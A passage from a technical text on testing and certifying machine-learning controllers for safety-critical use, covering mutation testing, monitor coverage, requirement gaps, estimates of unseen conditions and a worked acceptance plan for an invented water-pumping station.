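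The applicant therefore needs the rejection rate for real bad controllers, which the realism studies do not provide. They compared mutants with real faults in classifiers and did not track controllers in service. The earlier criterion of 29 rejections out of 29 also covered only one fault, the loss of 15% of the training data.

The assumption that half of all training runs produce a good controller also needs supporting data. To show that a single earlier controller fails on at most one day in 10,000, someone would have to run it for about 30,000 days without a failure. That is 14 times the number of days the assumption would save. A company that trains many similar controllers could spread this testing effort across them, provided that it applies the same tests to all of them and can justify treating them as similar.

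Littlewood and Rushby doubt how much such evidence can show. They write that engineers usually know very little about how much a software development method improves reliability even on average, and generally nothing about its contribution to a particular system. Salako and Muhammad still describe how best to derive partial priors from diverse evidence as an open question. Until someone collects the missing data, a mutation score can show that the acceptance tests are worth running, but it does not justify shortening the statistical test.

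### When the monitor misses the same cases

If the network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor catches 99% of dangerous outputs, the obvious calculation is:

10⁻⁴ per hour × (1 − 0.99) = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This calculation is right only if the monitor catches the network's real failures as reliably as it caught the injected ones. Suppose engineers measured the 99% by injecting wrong outputs on random days, almost none of which had a fire. In use, 90% of the network's failures occur during fires, when the monitor catches only 80% of them. It still catches 99% of the rest, so its coverage of real failures is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 99%, or 81.9%. The system then fails dangerously about 1.8 times in 100,000 hours, 18 times the calculated rate. All these figures are invented.

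A monitor that relies on the network's own confidence is especially vulnerable. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) reports that safety monitoring failed in 5.8% of cases and that high-confidence misclassifications made up 42% of those failures.

The same problem arises with two separately developed programs. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, it is tempting to claim one joint failure in a million. But suppose 1% of demands are difficult, each program fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on any other. Each still has an overall failure probability of one in 1,000, yet both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula:

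probability that both fail = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here pfd is the probability of failure on demand, and each θ measures how likely a program is to fail on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be difficult for both programs.

Experimental evidence also supports this dependence. In a study described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

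For very reliable systems, direct testing may not reveal that versions fail together more often than independence predicts. In another example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would predict about one joint failure in 10 billion hours. If the true joint rate were 1,000 times higher, or one in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely still show no joint failure.

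### A trip that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around the covariance when one channel is very simple. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that someone might credibly claim it has no design faults.

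They call the simple channel "possibly perfect", meaning that its design may never cause a critical failure. They assume that if this channel, B, is imperfect, it fails every time the complex channel, A, fails. The system can then fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect:

probability of system failure ≤ probability that A fails × probability that B is imperfect

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. A difficult night makes the network more likely to fail, but it does not affect whether the trip's design is perfect.

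The assessor's beliefs about the channels can still be related, for example if both designs rely on the same wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for such common problems, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value. For the pump, this gives the following invented calculation for overflow, treating each day as one demand:

- The network would let the water pass 4.5 metres on one day in 1,000.
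- The assessor sees a 1% chance that the trip's design is imperfect, which adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵.
- C adds another 10⁻⁵.
- The trip's hardware, with its average failure probability of 0.0088, adds 0.001 × 0.0088 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The total is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per day, or one overflow in roughly 35,000 days. Evidence such as the earlier worst-case test, at full pump speed and the lowest demand, could justify the 1% probability that the monitor is imperfect. 99% coverage in a fault injection campaign could not justify that figure, because a monitor that misses one wrong output in 100 is certainly imperfect.

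The argument also fails if the monitor is a neural network that nobody expects to be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but quasi-perfection is still a demanding claim for a learned monitor.

Like the nuclear regulators, Bye (2026) suggests in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that the safety claim may rest on conventional systems instead of the AI. He describes a learned controller in the chemical industry that, once trained, regulated the level of a tank perfectly, but notes that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

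### Reliability models for learned components

When the network itself has to meet a target, as it does for the hydrants, recent models divide its use into situations. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for systems of language-model agents. It estimates each agent's failure probability for each type of task and weights the results by how often each type occurs.

Suppose the pump's network fails on one ordinary day in 100,000 and on one fire day in 50. The station's log contains three fire days in 3,000, or one in 1,000, which gives a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per day. But with only three events, the true frequency could be as high as one in 387 at 95% confidence. The failure probability would then be 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, about twice as high. *More Agents, More Reliable?* accounts for this kind of uncertainty by using a range of possible profiles instead of a single one. Simulating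 more days would not reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from not knowing how often fires occur.

*CUBICS* (2026) continues the assessment after the component enters service. Engineers first state limits on the failure probability for each situation, and the method compares them with results from operation. The evaluation used a synthetic perception component in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, over 5,000 simulated cycles. If the cycles were spread evenly, each situation would have 625, which even without a failure could only show that the failure probability is below about 0.5%. The method could reveal that the pump's network performs poorly in one kind of weather, but showing a failure rate near the SIL 2 limit would take far more data.

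Other models are designed to get more information from each test. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong and Huang, 2021) combines a classifier's operational profile with evidence about its robustness, meaning whether its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that a reliability claim for the whole system must also reflect its architecture and any dependence between failures. The disturbances used to measure robustness should match those in operation, and a wrong output should count only if it corresponds to a system failure. For the pump, a slightly different speed after a small sensor error is usually harmless.

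Very small networks may not need a failure probability for their outputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) divides each input into a finite number of steps and checks the network's output for every combination. If the pump's network used 500 water levels, 100 demand forecasts and 100 electricity prices, it would have 5 million input combinations, few enough to check them all. The method compares each output with a formal definition of the correct answer, so someone would first have to decide the right pump speed in all 5 million cases, including those that the written requirements leave open.

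## Testing against incomplete requirements

A test can show that the pump's network has failed only if someone has defined failure for that situation. The requirements for a learned component always leave gaps, which come in three kinds:

| What is missing | Example from the pumping station | What tests can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The correct output outside a sample | Experienced operators have noted the right pump speed for 2,000 recorded situations and no others | The share of correct outputs in the sample |
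| Requirements on some aspects of behaviour | The designers have set limits for the water level, but not for how often the pump may start | The stated requirements, and relations between outputs |
| Some of the conditions of use | Nobody has thought of a night when the supply pipe freezes | A search for missing conditions, and an estimate of how often new ones occur |

When people know the correct output only for a sample, a requirement for correctness has to be stated as a probability. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of detecting stop signs with a probability of 91%, and suggests adding a confidence level. For the pump's network, 135 correct answers out of 135 would show with 99.9% confidence that at least 95% of its outputs are correct, because 0.95¹³⁵ is just below 0.001. But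 the operators may also be wrong. If they noted the wrong speed in 3% of the situations, a perfect network would score only 97%.

The second row describes a partial specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines a complete specification as one that allows exactly one output for each permitted input. A partial specification may allow several. For example, "below 1.5 metres, the pump runs at 80% speed or more" allows any speed from 80% to 100%. This requirement still applies to every possible demand forecast and electricity price, which no set of labelled examples can cover.

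The third gap never closes completely. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes defining every situation a vehicle will face as inherently impossible. It calls situations that can occur, however rarely, but that nobody has tested "unknown scenarios".

### Which tests still work

Salay and Czarnecki went through the software methods in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 to find out which ones suit machine learning. They reached these verdicts on the five methods for testing a software unit:

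| Method | Suitable for a learned component? |
|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | As far as the partial specification reaches |
| Interface test | Yes |
| Fault injection test | Yes, with faults that suit the type of model |
| Resource usage test | Yes |
| Back-to-back comparison of a design model and its code | No |

The usual ways of choosing test cases also work with a partial specification. For the 1.5-metre requirement, a tester could try levels of 1.49 and 1.51 metres.

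Salay and Czarnecki also calculated what share of the standard's methods remains usable when either the specification or an interpretable implementation is missing. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four integrity levels. Without a specification, 52% of the testing methods remain usable, along with 50% of the verification methods, such as inspection and static analysis. With a complete specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. Missing requirements therefore limit testing more than an uninterpretable implementation does. The pump's network has both problems, and Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for that combination.

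The percentages are out of date. The 2018 edition still lists the same five kinds of test, but it puts them in a single table with reviews and analyses, and adds pair programming and another kind of static analysis. The verdicts on the individual tests are still useful because they depend on what each test requires rather than on how the tables are arranged.

Salay and Czarnecki also propose avoiding some gaps by writing a conventional program, instead of training a network, when developers can specify a safety requirement completely. Sometimes a stricter requirement makes this possible. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but a requirement to detect every obstacle within 10 metres covers pedestrians without defining them. For the pump, the designers could require full speed whenever the level is below 2 metres. This would waste some money on electricity, but it takes only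 a few lines of code and is easy to test.

### One run, three scores

The choice of oracle can change a mutation score more than the choice of tests. In an invented run, an engineer makes 200 mutants of the pump's controller, none of them equivalent, and allows for the random differences between training runs. The tests give these results:

| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Breaks a stated requirement that the original meets | 90 |
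| Differs from the original but breaks no stated requirement | 80 |
| Shows no difference from the original | 30 |

The engineer can calculate three scores from them:

- 170/200, or 85%, if every difference from the original counts as a kill;
- 90/200, or 45%, if only a broken requirement counts;
- 90/120, or 75%, if the 80 undecided mutants are set aside.

The 85% measures how sensitive the tests are to change. The 45% is the share of faulty controllers that the tests would reject using the requirements as written. This figure is closest to what the assessor wants to know, because whoever tests the next controller will have no original to compare it with.

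The 75% score is easy to inflate, although it looks like a reasonable compromise. Suppose the engineer adds some undemanding tests, and under these tests ten of the 30 undetected mutants run the pump slightly faster than the original without breaking a requirement. Those ten join the undecided group, and the score rises to 90/110, or 82%, although the tests catch no additional violations. An applicant should therefore report all three counts, whichever score the acceptance criterion uses.

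The 80 undecided mutants can also help improve the requirements. Suppose 50 of them start the pump more than 20 times a day, while the original never starts it more than six times. The requirements do not limit the number of starts, so the engineer asks the manufacturer, who allows ten a day. With this limit added, the tests reject 140 of the 200 mutants, or 70%.

### Why agreement with the original proves little

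The 85% figure is based on treating the original controller as correct. If its training data contained no fires, the controller may run the pump too slowly while the fire brigade is drawing water. A mutant trained with different settings might do better and fill the tank sooner, but the tests would kill it because its behavior differs from the original's.

A controller that matches the original in every test may also have the same mistakes. The speed limiter in the first section had a perfect mutation score even though its limit was wrong, and a learned controller can have many such errors.

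Comparing a retrained controller with the original is still useful if the original has a long record of safe operation. Engineers can then examine where the two differ, but someone has to decide which is right.

### Counting only broken properties

Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, use a stated property as the oracle. A test kills a mutant with respect to the property if:

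1. the original satisfies the property in that test;
2. the mutant violates it in the same test.

The score leaves out every mutant that no possible test could kill in this way:

score = mutants killed with respect to the property / mutants that some test could kill with respect to it

For the pump, the property could be "the level never falls below 1 metre". Suppose that on a night with heavy demand the lowest level is 1.6 metres with the original, 1.3 with mutant A and 0.8 with mutant B. Ordinary mutation testing counts both mutants as killed, but only B breaks the property. On a harder night the level might fall to 1.2 metres with the original and 0.9 with mutant A, and that test would kill A for breaking the property too.

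Bartocci and colleagues tried this on models of two conventional controllers. The first, an automatic transmission, had to keep the car below 120 miles per hour and the engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The second controlled an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, and had to bring them, within a set time, close to the position the pilot commanded. One group of tests used inputs spread evenly over the permitted range, while the other used inputs aimed at making each mutant violate the required property.

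| Controller | Tests | Killed by any difference | Killed by a broken property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, 47 mutants | Evenly spread | 100% | 53% |
| Transmission, 47 mutants | Aimed at the property | 98% | 57% |
| Elevators, 83 mutants | Evenly spread | 89% | 47% |
| Elevators, 83 mutants | Aimed at the property | 84% | 42% |

Even the tests aimed at the property missed about half the mutants. None of the tests made any of the ten mutants with a changed comparison operator violate the property. Such mutants also tended to survive in the nuclear device and the airborne systems.

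A low score could mean that many mutants never violate the property. To check, the researchers ran a search using the location of each fault. It looked for inputs with which the original satisfied the property, the mutant violated it, and the fault changed the internal signals as much as possible. The search found such inputs for all 130 mutants, so every miss was due to weak tests. Sixteen tests would have been enough to catch them all, four for the transmission and 12 for the elevators.

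The pump's engineer could run a similar search on the 80 undecided mutants, using the margin by which a run satisfies the property. For mutant A, the margin falls from 0.3 metres on the first night to −0.1 on the second, so the search is moving in the right direction. If it finds a night on which a mutant empties the tank, the requirement was adequate and the tests were too easy. If it finds none, the mutant may be harmless, or its fault may affect something the requirements do not cover, but the failed search cannot prove either.

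Both controllers in the study always behave the same way in the same test, whereas a learned controller would need a statistical comparison over many nights. The study also checked only one property per controller, and a mutant that satisfies one property may violate another.

### Changing the requirements instead of the controller

An engineer can also mutate the requirements to find out whether the tests check every part of them. Suppose one requirement for the pump is: "When the level falls below 2 metres, the pump reaches at least 80% speed within 5 minutes and holds it until the level reaches 2.5 metres." The engineer already has recordings of 1,000 runs, some by the original controller and some by mutants. Checking them against altered versions of the requirement needs no new simulation. These are invented results:

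| Change to the requirement | Runs whose verdict changes |
|---|---|
| 80% becomes 60% | 14 |
| 2 metres becomes 1.5 metres | 6 |
| The pump need not hold its speed until 2.5 metres | 3 |
| 5 minutes becomes 15 minutes | 0 |

The zero means the tests cannot distinguish a 5-minute limit from a 15-minute one. Perhaps no recorded controller reacted late. If so, the engineer needs a mutant or an injected fault that delays the pump. The engineer should also ask why the limit is 5 minutes. If the level falls by 2 centimetres a minute, an extra ten minutes lowers it by only 20 centimetres, but a fire could drain the tank much faster.

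Tightening a requirement can also reveal gaps. Suppose the response time limit is cut from 5 minutes to 2, and the original component still passes but 20 of the undecided mutants fail. The stricter limit would settle those 20 cases, but the designers should adopt it only if a slower response would do harm. If they choose limits merely because the original meets them, they are again using the original as the standard of correctness.

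*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) applies mutation to the specification of a task that several language-model agents share. Because the specification controls the agents, each mutant has to be run again, three times per test. One criterion kills a mutant if the agents use different tools or delegate work differently in at least two of the three runs. A safety criterion kills it only if the agents successfully use a tool that the original specification forbids. The distinction between a difference and a violation also appears, then, outside control software.

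Mutating a requirement cannot produce a requirement on a new subject. For example, changing a limit on the water level cannot create a limit on pump starts. To find missing subjects, the engineer can list everything the controller affects, such as water level, pressure, motor temperature and number of starts, and check whether each appears in at least one requirement.

### Relations between outputs as an oracle

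Sometimes nobody knows the right pump speed, but everyone agrees how the speeds in two situations should be related. Salay and Czarnecki define an equivariant as a known change in the input that must cause a known change in the output:

F(g(input)) = g′(F(input))

Here F is the component, g changes its input and g′ changes its output. If the output must stay the same, the relation is an invariant. For example, a pedestrian in a photograph must still be classified as a pedestrian after moving one pixel to the right. Testing with such relations is called metamorphic testing.

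These are three relations for the pump:

| Relation | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 metres, the electricity price does not affect the speed | The speed is 95% at a low price and 40% at a high one |
| In a station with two identical tanks and pumps, exchanging the tanks' inputs exchanges the pump speeds | Speeds of 70% and 50% become 60% and 60% |
| With all other inputs equal, a lower level never leads to a lower speed | The speed is 60% at 3.0 metres and 50% at 2.5 metres |

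The price relation is an invariant, and the exchange of tanks is an equivariant. The relation between level and speed is an inequality, so Salay and Czarnecki's definition doesn't cover it, but it works the same way.

These tests take little effort because they need no labelled answers. A simulated day contains 1,440 decisions, and the engineer can repeat each decision made with the water level below 1.5 metres, changing only the electricity price. If the weights are fixed and the network keeps no memory of earlier inputs, a single clear difference is a violation, and no statistics are needed. Comparing whole days is harder because a different speed in one minute changes the water level in the next.

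Relations can also settle some of the 80 undecided mutants. A mutant that slows the pump when electricity is expensive and the tank is almost empty violates the first relation, even if the tank never ran dry during the tests because demand was too low.

A controller that always ran the pump at 60% would satisfy all three relations but could still let the tank run dry, so the relations have to supplement limits on the water level. Relations can also be wrong. If a main has burst, pumping harder as the level falls may flood the street, so a person who knows the station should approve each relation and state when it applies.

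### Fault injection when only the hazard limits are known

Fault injection needs less complete requirements than mutation testing, because its main purpose is to find out whether a fault leads to harm. Suppose the only requirement for the pump is that the level stays between 1 and 4.5 metres. An engineer freezes the level sensor in 500 invented runs with the protection connected:

| Outcome | Runs |
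|---|---|
| The level leaves its limits | 15 |
| The pump speed changes, but the level stays within its limits | 185 |
| The fault has no effect | 300 |

The 15 runs are failures whatever the missing requirements are. Some of the 185 may also be harmful, for example because the pump started so often that the motor overheated. The share of harmful runs is therefore between 3% and 40%. The applicant can still claim a coverage figure for a named hazard, such as overflow or an empty tank, but should not claim coverage of "dangerous failures" in general. Recording motor temperature and pump starts during the campaign would let someone classify the 185 runs once a requirement exists.

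Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes a way to choose faults when little besides the hazards is specified. The engineer begins with a hazard analysis, identifies commands that could be unsafe, and traces each one to a possible cause. For the pump, the unsafe command could be a low speed during a fire, caused by a missing demand forecast. The engineer would then inject a fault that suppresses the forecast between 20:00 and 20:30 on a night with a fire. Shin criticises property-based mutation testing for neglecting such faults in the messages between parts of a system.

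He distinguishes two results:

- A mutant is weakly killed if the fault changes the controller's commands without changing the safety outcome.
- It is strongly killed if the fault breaks a safety limit that the original system respected.

If no test even weakly kills a mutant, Shin would treat it as approximately equivalent. Otherwise he would require at least one test that strongly kills it, which can be impossible. A 1-centimetre error in the level reading changes the pump speed slightly, but there may be no night on which this empties the tank. An applicant who used the rule as an acceptance criterion could fail because the system is too robust. The paper sets out a vision and contains no experiments. Shin notes that simulators can give slightly different results each time, which would make a weak kill hard to recognise.

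### Looking for conditions that nobody listed

None of these methods will on its own add a frozen supply pipe to the tests. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare, severe event can affect safety as much as a frequent, mild one, so rare conditions matter more than their frequency suggests.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose collecting test data by looking for particular kinds of weakness:

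1. Choose a measure of data quality, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply the measure to the test data. If the result misses its target, add data.
3. Test the component on the new data. If its performance falls, the data have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another measure.

The researchers tried this on two image networks. One, which recognised stop signs, missed 3.33% of them in the original test data. Snow was not among the conditions covered, and when the researchers added artificial snow, the network missed 32.6%. They then added a monitor that rejected unfamiliar images, and the network missed 7.9% of the signs in the images that remained. An assessor would also need to know how many images the monitor rejected, because it could lower the miss rate by rejecting nearly everything.

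The other network marked railway tracks in images. Its test data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of listed labels, or 99.7%, but the images showed only sunny, rainy and cloudy weather. Adding artificial fog reduced the overlap between the areas the network marked and the correct areas from 57.7% to 43.9%. A coverage figure can be close to 100% because the list of conditions is too short.

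For the pump, the engineer could list season, weather, electricity price, fire and motor wear, and check whether the test nights include every pair of conditions. Suppose no test night has both frost and fire. The engineer adds nights that do and finds that the controller fails on 12% of them, compared with 2% of the earlier nights. That is a reason to add more frosty nights and to ask what else frost affects, which may lead someone to think of the supply pipe.

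Sahu and Carlan altered existing images instead of collecting new ones, so their figures depend on how realistic the added snow and fog were. They also generated images to activate combinations of the network's neurons that the test data had not activated. The network missed 98% of the stop signs in these images, but it is unclear whether anything like them would ever appear on a road.

The third step favours data on which the component does badly, so the applicant should keep these nights separate from the randomly drawn days used for statistical testing.

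### Estimating how much remains unseen

The Good-Turing estimate is a way to judge how often new situations will still appear. Engineers sort the recorded situations into types, count the types that have occurred exactly once, and divide by the total number of records:

probability that the next situation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of situations recorded

If we remove a day from the log at random, its type will be missing from the remaining days only if it occurred exactly once. The share of days whose type occurred exactly once therefore estimates how often another day would be of a type not yet in the log.

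In an invented log, engineers have sorted 1,000 days by season, weather, demand, electricity price and fires:

| How often the type occurred | Number of types | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 9 | 18 |
| Three to nine times | 20 | 100 |
| Ten times or more | 15 | 870 |

The estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so the station should expect a new type of day about every 83 days. It depends on three assumptions:

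- The days are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. A log from a single wet summer does not meet this assumption.
- The engineers define the types without looking at the counts.
- The records contain the factors that matter. If nobody recorded frost, a frosty day looks like any other winter day, and the estimate does not include it.

The estimate depends heavily on how the engineers define a type of day. If they also separated the days by wind direction, 90 types might occur only once and the estimate would rise to 9%, even though wind hardly affects the pump. They should therefore use only factors that could affect the controller or the water supply, and give the assessor a list of those factors.

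*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examines a related measure, the total probability of situations with fewer than a chosen number of records. In data from wearable motion sensors, adding sensor tilt and movement intensity raised the number of situation types from 14 to 44 and then to 78. Each refinement increased the share of poorly covered situations. With even finer types, situations with fewer than five records made up about 95% of the probability.

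However, their calculation misses unseen situations because it uses each type's share of the recorded data as its probability, which gives a type with no records a probability of zero. In the pump's log, types seen fewer than three times would account for 30 of 1,000 days, or 3%, with nothing added for types that have never occurred. Some of their measurements also overlapped by half, so they were not independent. The increase with finer types is plausible, but an applicant should calculate the Good-Turing estimate separately.

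### Deciding when to stop looking

A new type of day is not necessarily dangerous, so the applicant may prefer to count types of failure. Suppose 20,000 simulated days produce failures of six types, three of which occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 3/20,000, or one new type of failure in about 6,700 days. This estimate is not an upper limit. It would be zero if every type had occurred at least twice, and nobody should use that zero as a safety claim.

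An ordinary confidence limit is valid only if the applicant fixes the number of runs in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it.

The method works like a series of bets. To test whether the probability of a new type of failure is still at least u, the engineer starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after every run:

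new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (u − x))

Here x is 1 if the run reveals a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. If the true probability that a run reveals a new type of failure is at least u, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below u.

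With u = 0.001 and λ = 1, the stake reaches 20 after 2,998 runs without a new type of failure. A single new type would cut the stake to a thousandth of its value. New types are common early in testing, so Li and colleagues divide the stake among bets of different sizes that begin at different times. Their full method therefore needs more than 2,998 runs even if no new type appears, but it can recover from new types that appear early. On records of people working with coding agents, the method gave a tighter limit than one based on the Good-Turing estimate, even when the Good-Turing limit was valid for only one check.

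An applicant could propose this limit as one of the validation targets that ISO 21448 requires. The test days must be independent and match the conditions of use, although an extension of the method allows for a known difference between the two. The controller must also stay the same, so if the engineers retrain the network after a failure, they have to start again. If they leave the network unchanged and add a low-level switch, they can treat every failure that the switch prevents as already known and continue testing.

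The method also requires someone to recognise each failure. It can account for an empty tank even when the cause is unexpected, because an empty tank breaks a stated limit. But if the requirements cover only the water level, a run still counts as a success when pumping too fast stirs up sediment and clouds the drinking water.

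## Writing and judging an acceptance plan

Before any testing, an acceptance plan lists the claims an applicant wants to make and the results that would support them. The plan below is for the pumping station, and all its figures are invented.

### Dividing the risk

The designers have now added a separate low-level switch, which runs the pump at full speed whenever the water falls to 1.5 metres. The worst-case test of the high-level trip already covers overflow. An empty tank is harder to rule out because, in a large fire, the hydrants draw water faster than the pump can replace it. The low-level switch therefore helps only if the network has kept enough water in the tank.

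Keeping the tank above 1 metre for the hydrants is a SIL 2 function, so it must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The designers divide this limit among three causes:

- Mistakes by the network may cause 0.50 failures per million hours.
- A stuck level reading, a drifting reading and a damaged weight may together cause 0.34. Each occurs about once in ten years, and the switch has to catch 99% of them.
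- Failures of the switch, the pump and the power supply may cause 0.16.

### The plan

| Claim | Measurement | Pass mark | Confidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switch catches at least 99% of each kind of fault | Inject 473 faults of each kind that would empty the tank without the switch | At most one miss per kind | 95% | Improve the protection and repeat with new faults |
| The tests reject at least 90% of harmful controllers | Train 46 controllers with each of three mistakes: 15% of the data missing, no input for the fire brigade's demand, training stopped early | At most one accepted per mistake | 95% | Improve the tests and train new mutants |
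| The tests reject at most 10% of healthy controllers | Train 46 controllers without a deliberate mistake | At most one rejected | 95% | Check that they really are healthy, then correct the tests |
| The network and switch together let the tank run low on at most one day in 83,000 | Simulate 250,000 randomly drawn days | No failure | 95% | Find the cause, change the design and start again with new days |
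| The requirements settle nearly all the behaviour that the tests reveal | Make 200 other mutants and count those that differ from the original but break no requirement | At most 20 undecided | None (a judgement) | Write the missing requirements and check the recordings again |

The tests in the second and third rows are the 1,000 difficult nights, with a limit of 32 failures. The controller that will run the pump has to pass them too. On these nights, every intervention by the trip or the switch counts as a failure. On the 250,000 random days, the protection works normally and only a level below 1 metre counts as a failure. Fires occur on one random day in 387, which is the upper confidence limit on their frequency from the station's log. The assessor uses a separate simulator, built from the fire brigade's records, to confirm that the harmful controllers really are harmful.

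*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a rule, set in advance, for combining several thresholds into one decision. The rule in this plan is that every row must pass. If the total risk is above the SIL 2 limit, at least one cause exceeds its share, and the test for that cause would pass it at most 5% of the time. The overall decision therefore has 95% confidence, provided that the fault frequencies and hardware failure rates are correct.

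However, a good design can easily fail at least one of the three tests. With 299 faults of each kind and no misses allowed, a switch that catches 99.9% of faults would pass all three only 41% of the time. With 473 faults of each kind and one miss allowed per kind, it would pass all three 77% of the time, so the extra injections are worth making.

The plan needs 384 trained controllers. At two hours each, training takes 32 days on one computer. At a tenth of a second per decision, running them all through the 1,000 nights takes another 640 days, and simulating the 250,000 random days takes 417 days of computing. With 100 computers, the whole plan takes about 11 days.

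### Two sets of results

Two applicants, each with their own controller and simulator, submit these results:

| Measurement | Pass mark | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed faults: stuck reading, drift, damaged weight | At most 1 each | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Accepted mutants: missing data | At most 1 of 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted mutants: no fire input | At most 1 of 46 | 1 | 9 |
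| Accepted mutants: training stopped early | At most 1 of 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected healthy controllers | At most 1 of 46 | 1 | 0 |
| Failures in 250,000 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided mutants | At most 20 of 200 | 12 | 70 |
| Mutation score, counting any difference | None | 85% | 95% |

Applicant A passes. Applicant B has the higher mutation score but fails two rows.

B's tests compare the pump speed with the original controller's minute by minute, so they detect almost any change. But only 120 of the 190 mutants they detect break a requirement. A's tests detect 170 mutants, 158 of which break a requirement.

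The nine accepted controllers are the more serious problem. They have no information about when the fire brigade is drawing water, and in the assessor's simulator they can leave the hydrants dry. The assessor finds that B's simulator ends every fire after 20 minutes, before the level has fallen far. The mutants exposed this fault, which the failure-free days could not have done. B's 250,000 failure-free days therefore include no long fires, and the absence of failures is weak evidence that the hydrants will have water.

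B has to correct the simulator and write the missing requirements. All of B's results came from that simulator, so B also has to repeat every row with new mutants, faults and days.

### Where thresholds come from

The limits for the switch and the network come from the risk target for the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives limits in a similar way for a network that warns pilots of no-entry signs at an airport. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and six detections confirm the sign, so the system misses it only if the network fails on at least seven images. A miss rate of 0.124 per image just meets the limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. Checking the rate with the chosen tolerance takes at least 26,393 independent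 samples.

The calculation assumes that misses in successive images are independent. For example, fog might hide the sign in all 12 images during one of every 1,000 taxi operations (an invented figure). Fog alone would then cause five times the permitted number of missed signs, but the average miss rate per image would barely change. The pump's plan avoids a similar problem by counting whole days instead of minutes.

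A threshold can also be based on the performance of whatever the component replaces. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) suggest asking how many stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles. From that rate they derive a requirement for individual images, which in their example is to detect the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres.

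Records of the old component may be too sparse for this. Suppose the pump's old controller let the tank run low twice in 20 years, an average of once every 3,650 days. With two events, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 1,000 days to one in 30,000. Running both controllers on the same simulated days would give a more precise comparison. Even then, matching the old controller is not enough if the old controller would not meet the SIL 2 limit.

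Other thresholds, such as 20 undecided mutants or a 90% chance of rejecting a harmful controller, are judgements that do not follow from the risk target. The applicant should label them as judgements in the plan and record who chose them and why, so that an assessor can disagree with the reasons.

It helps to distinguish two kinds of risk acceptance criterion. One is a fixed target, such as the SIL 2 limit, which the applicant has to meet with a stated confidence. The other is the ALARP principle, under which the applicant keeps reducing risk as long as the effort is reasonable. They are complementary because a controller can be as good as current technology allows and still be too dangerous, or meet the target while an easy improvement remains undone.

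In the pump's plan, the failure-free days and the switch's coverage support the fixed target. The harmful and healthy controllers show whether the tests behind that claim can be trusted. The undecided mutants fall mainly under ALARP, because nobody knows what number of them is safe. The applicant could add a rule for when to stop trying to settle them. For example, if one week of reviewing requirements settles 50 mutants, the next settles eight and the third settles one, a fourth week is probably not worthwhile.

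### Placing the evidence in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Paterson and colleagues present a six-stage method for building one, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The pump's evidence enters at these stages:

1. **Scope:** the hazard of an empty tank, the SIL 2 limit and the network's share of it.
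2. **Requirements:** the thresholds, the reasons for them and the review of undecided mutants.
3. **Data:** the training records, the developers' own test data and the separate verification data.
4. **Learning:** the development log and the developers' internal test results.
5. **Verification:** the 250,000 days, the difficult nights, and the harmful and healthy controllers.
6. **Deployment:** fault injection with the real switch, and monitoring in use.

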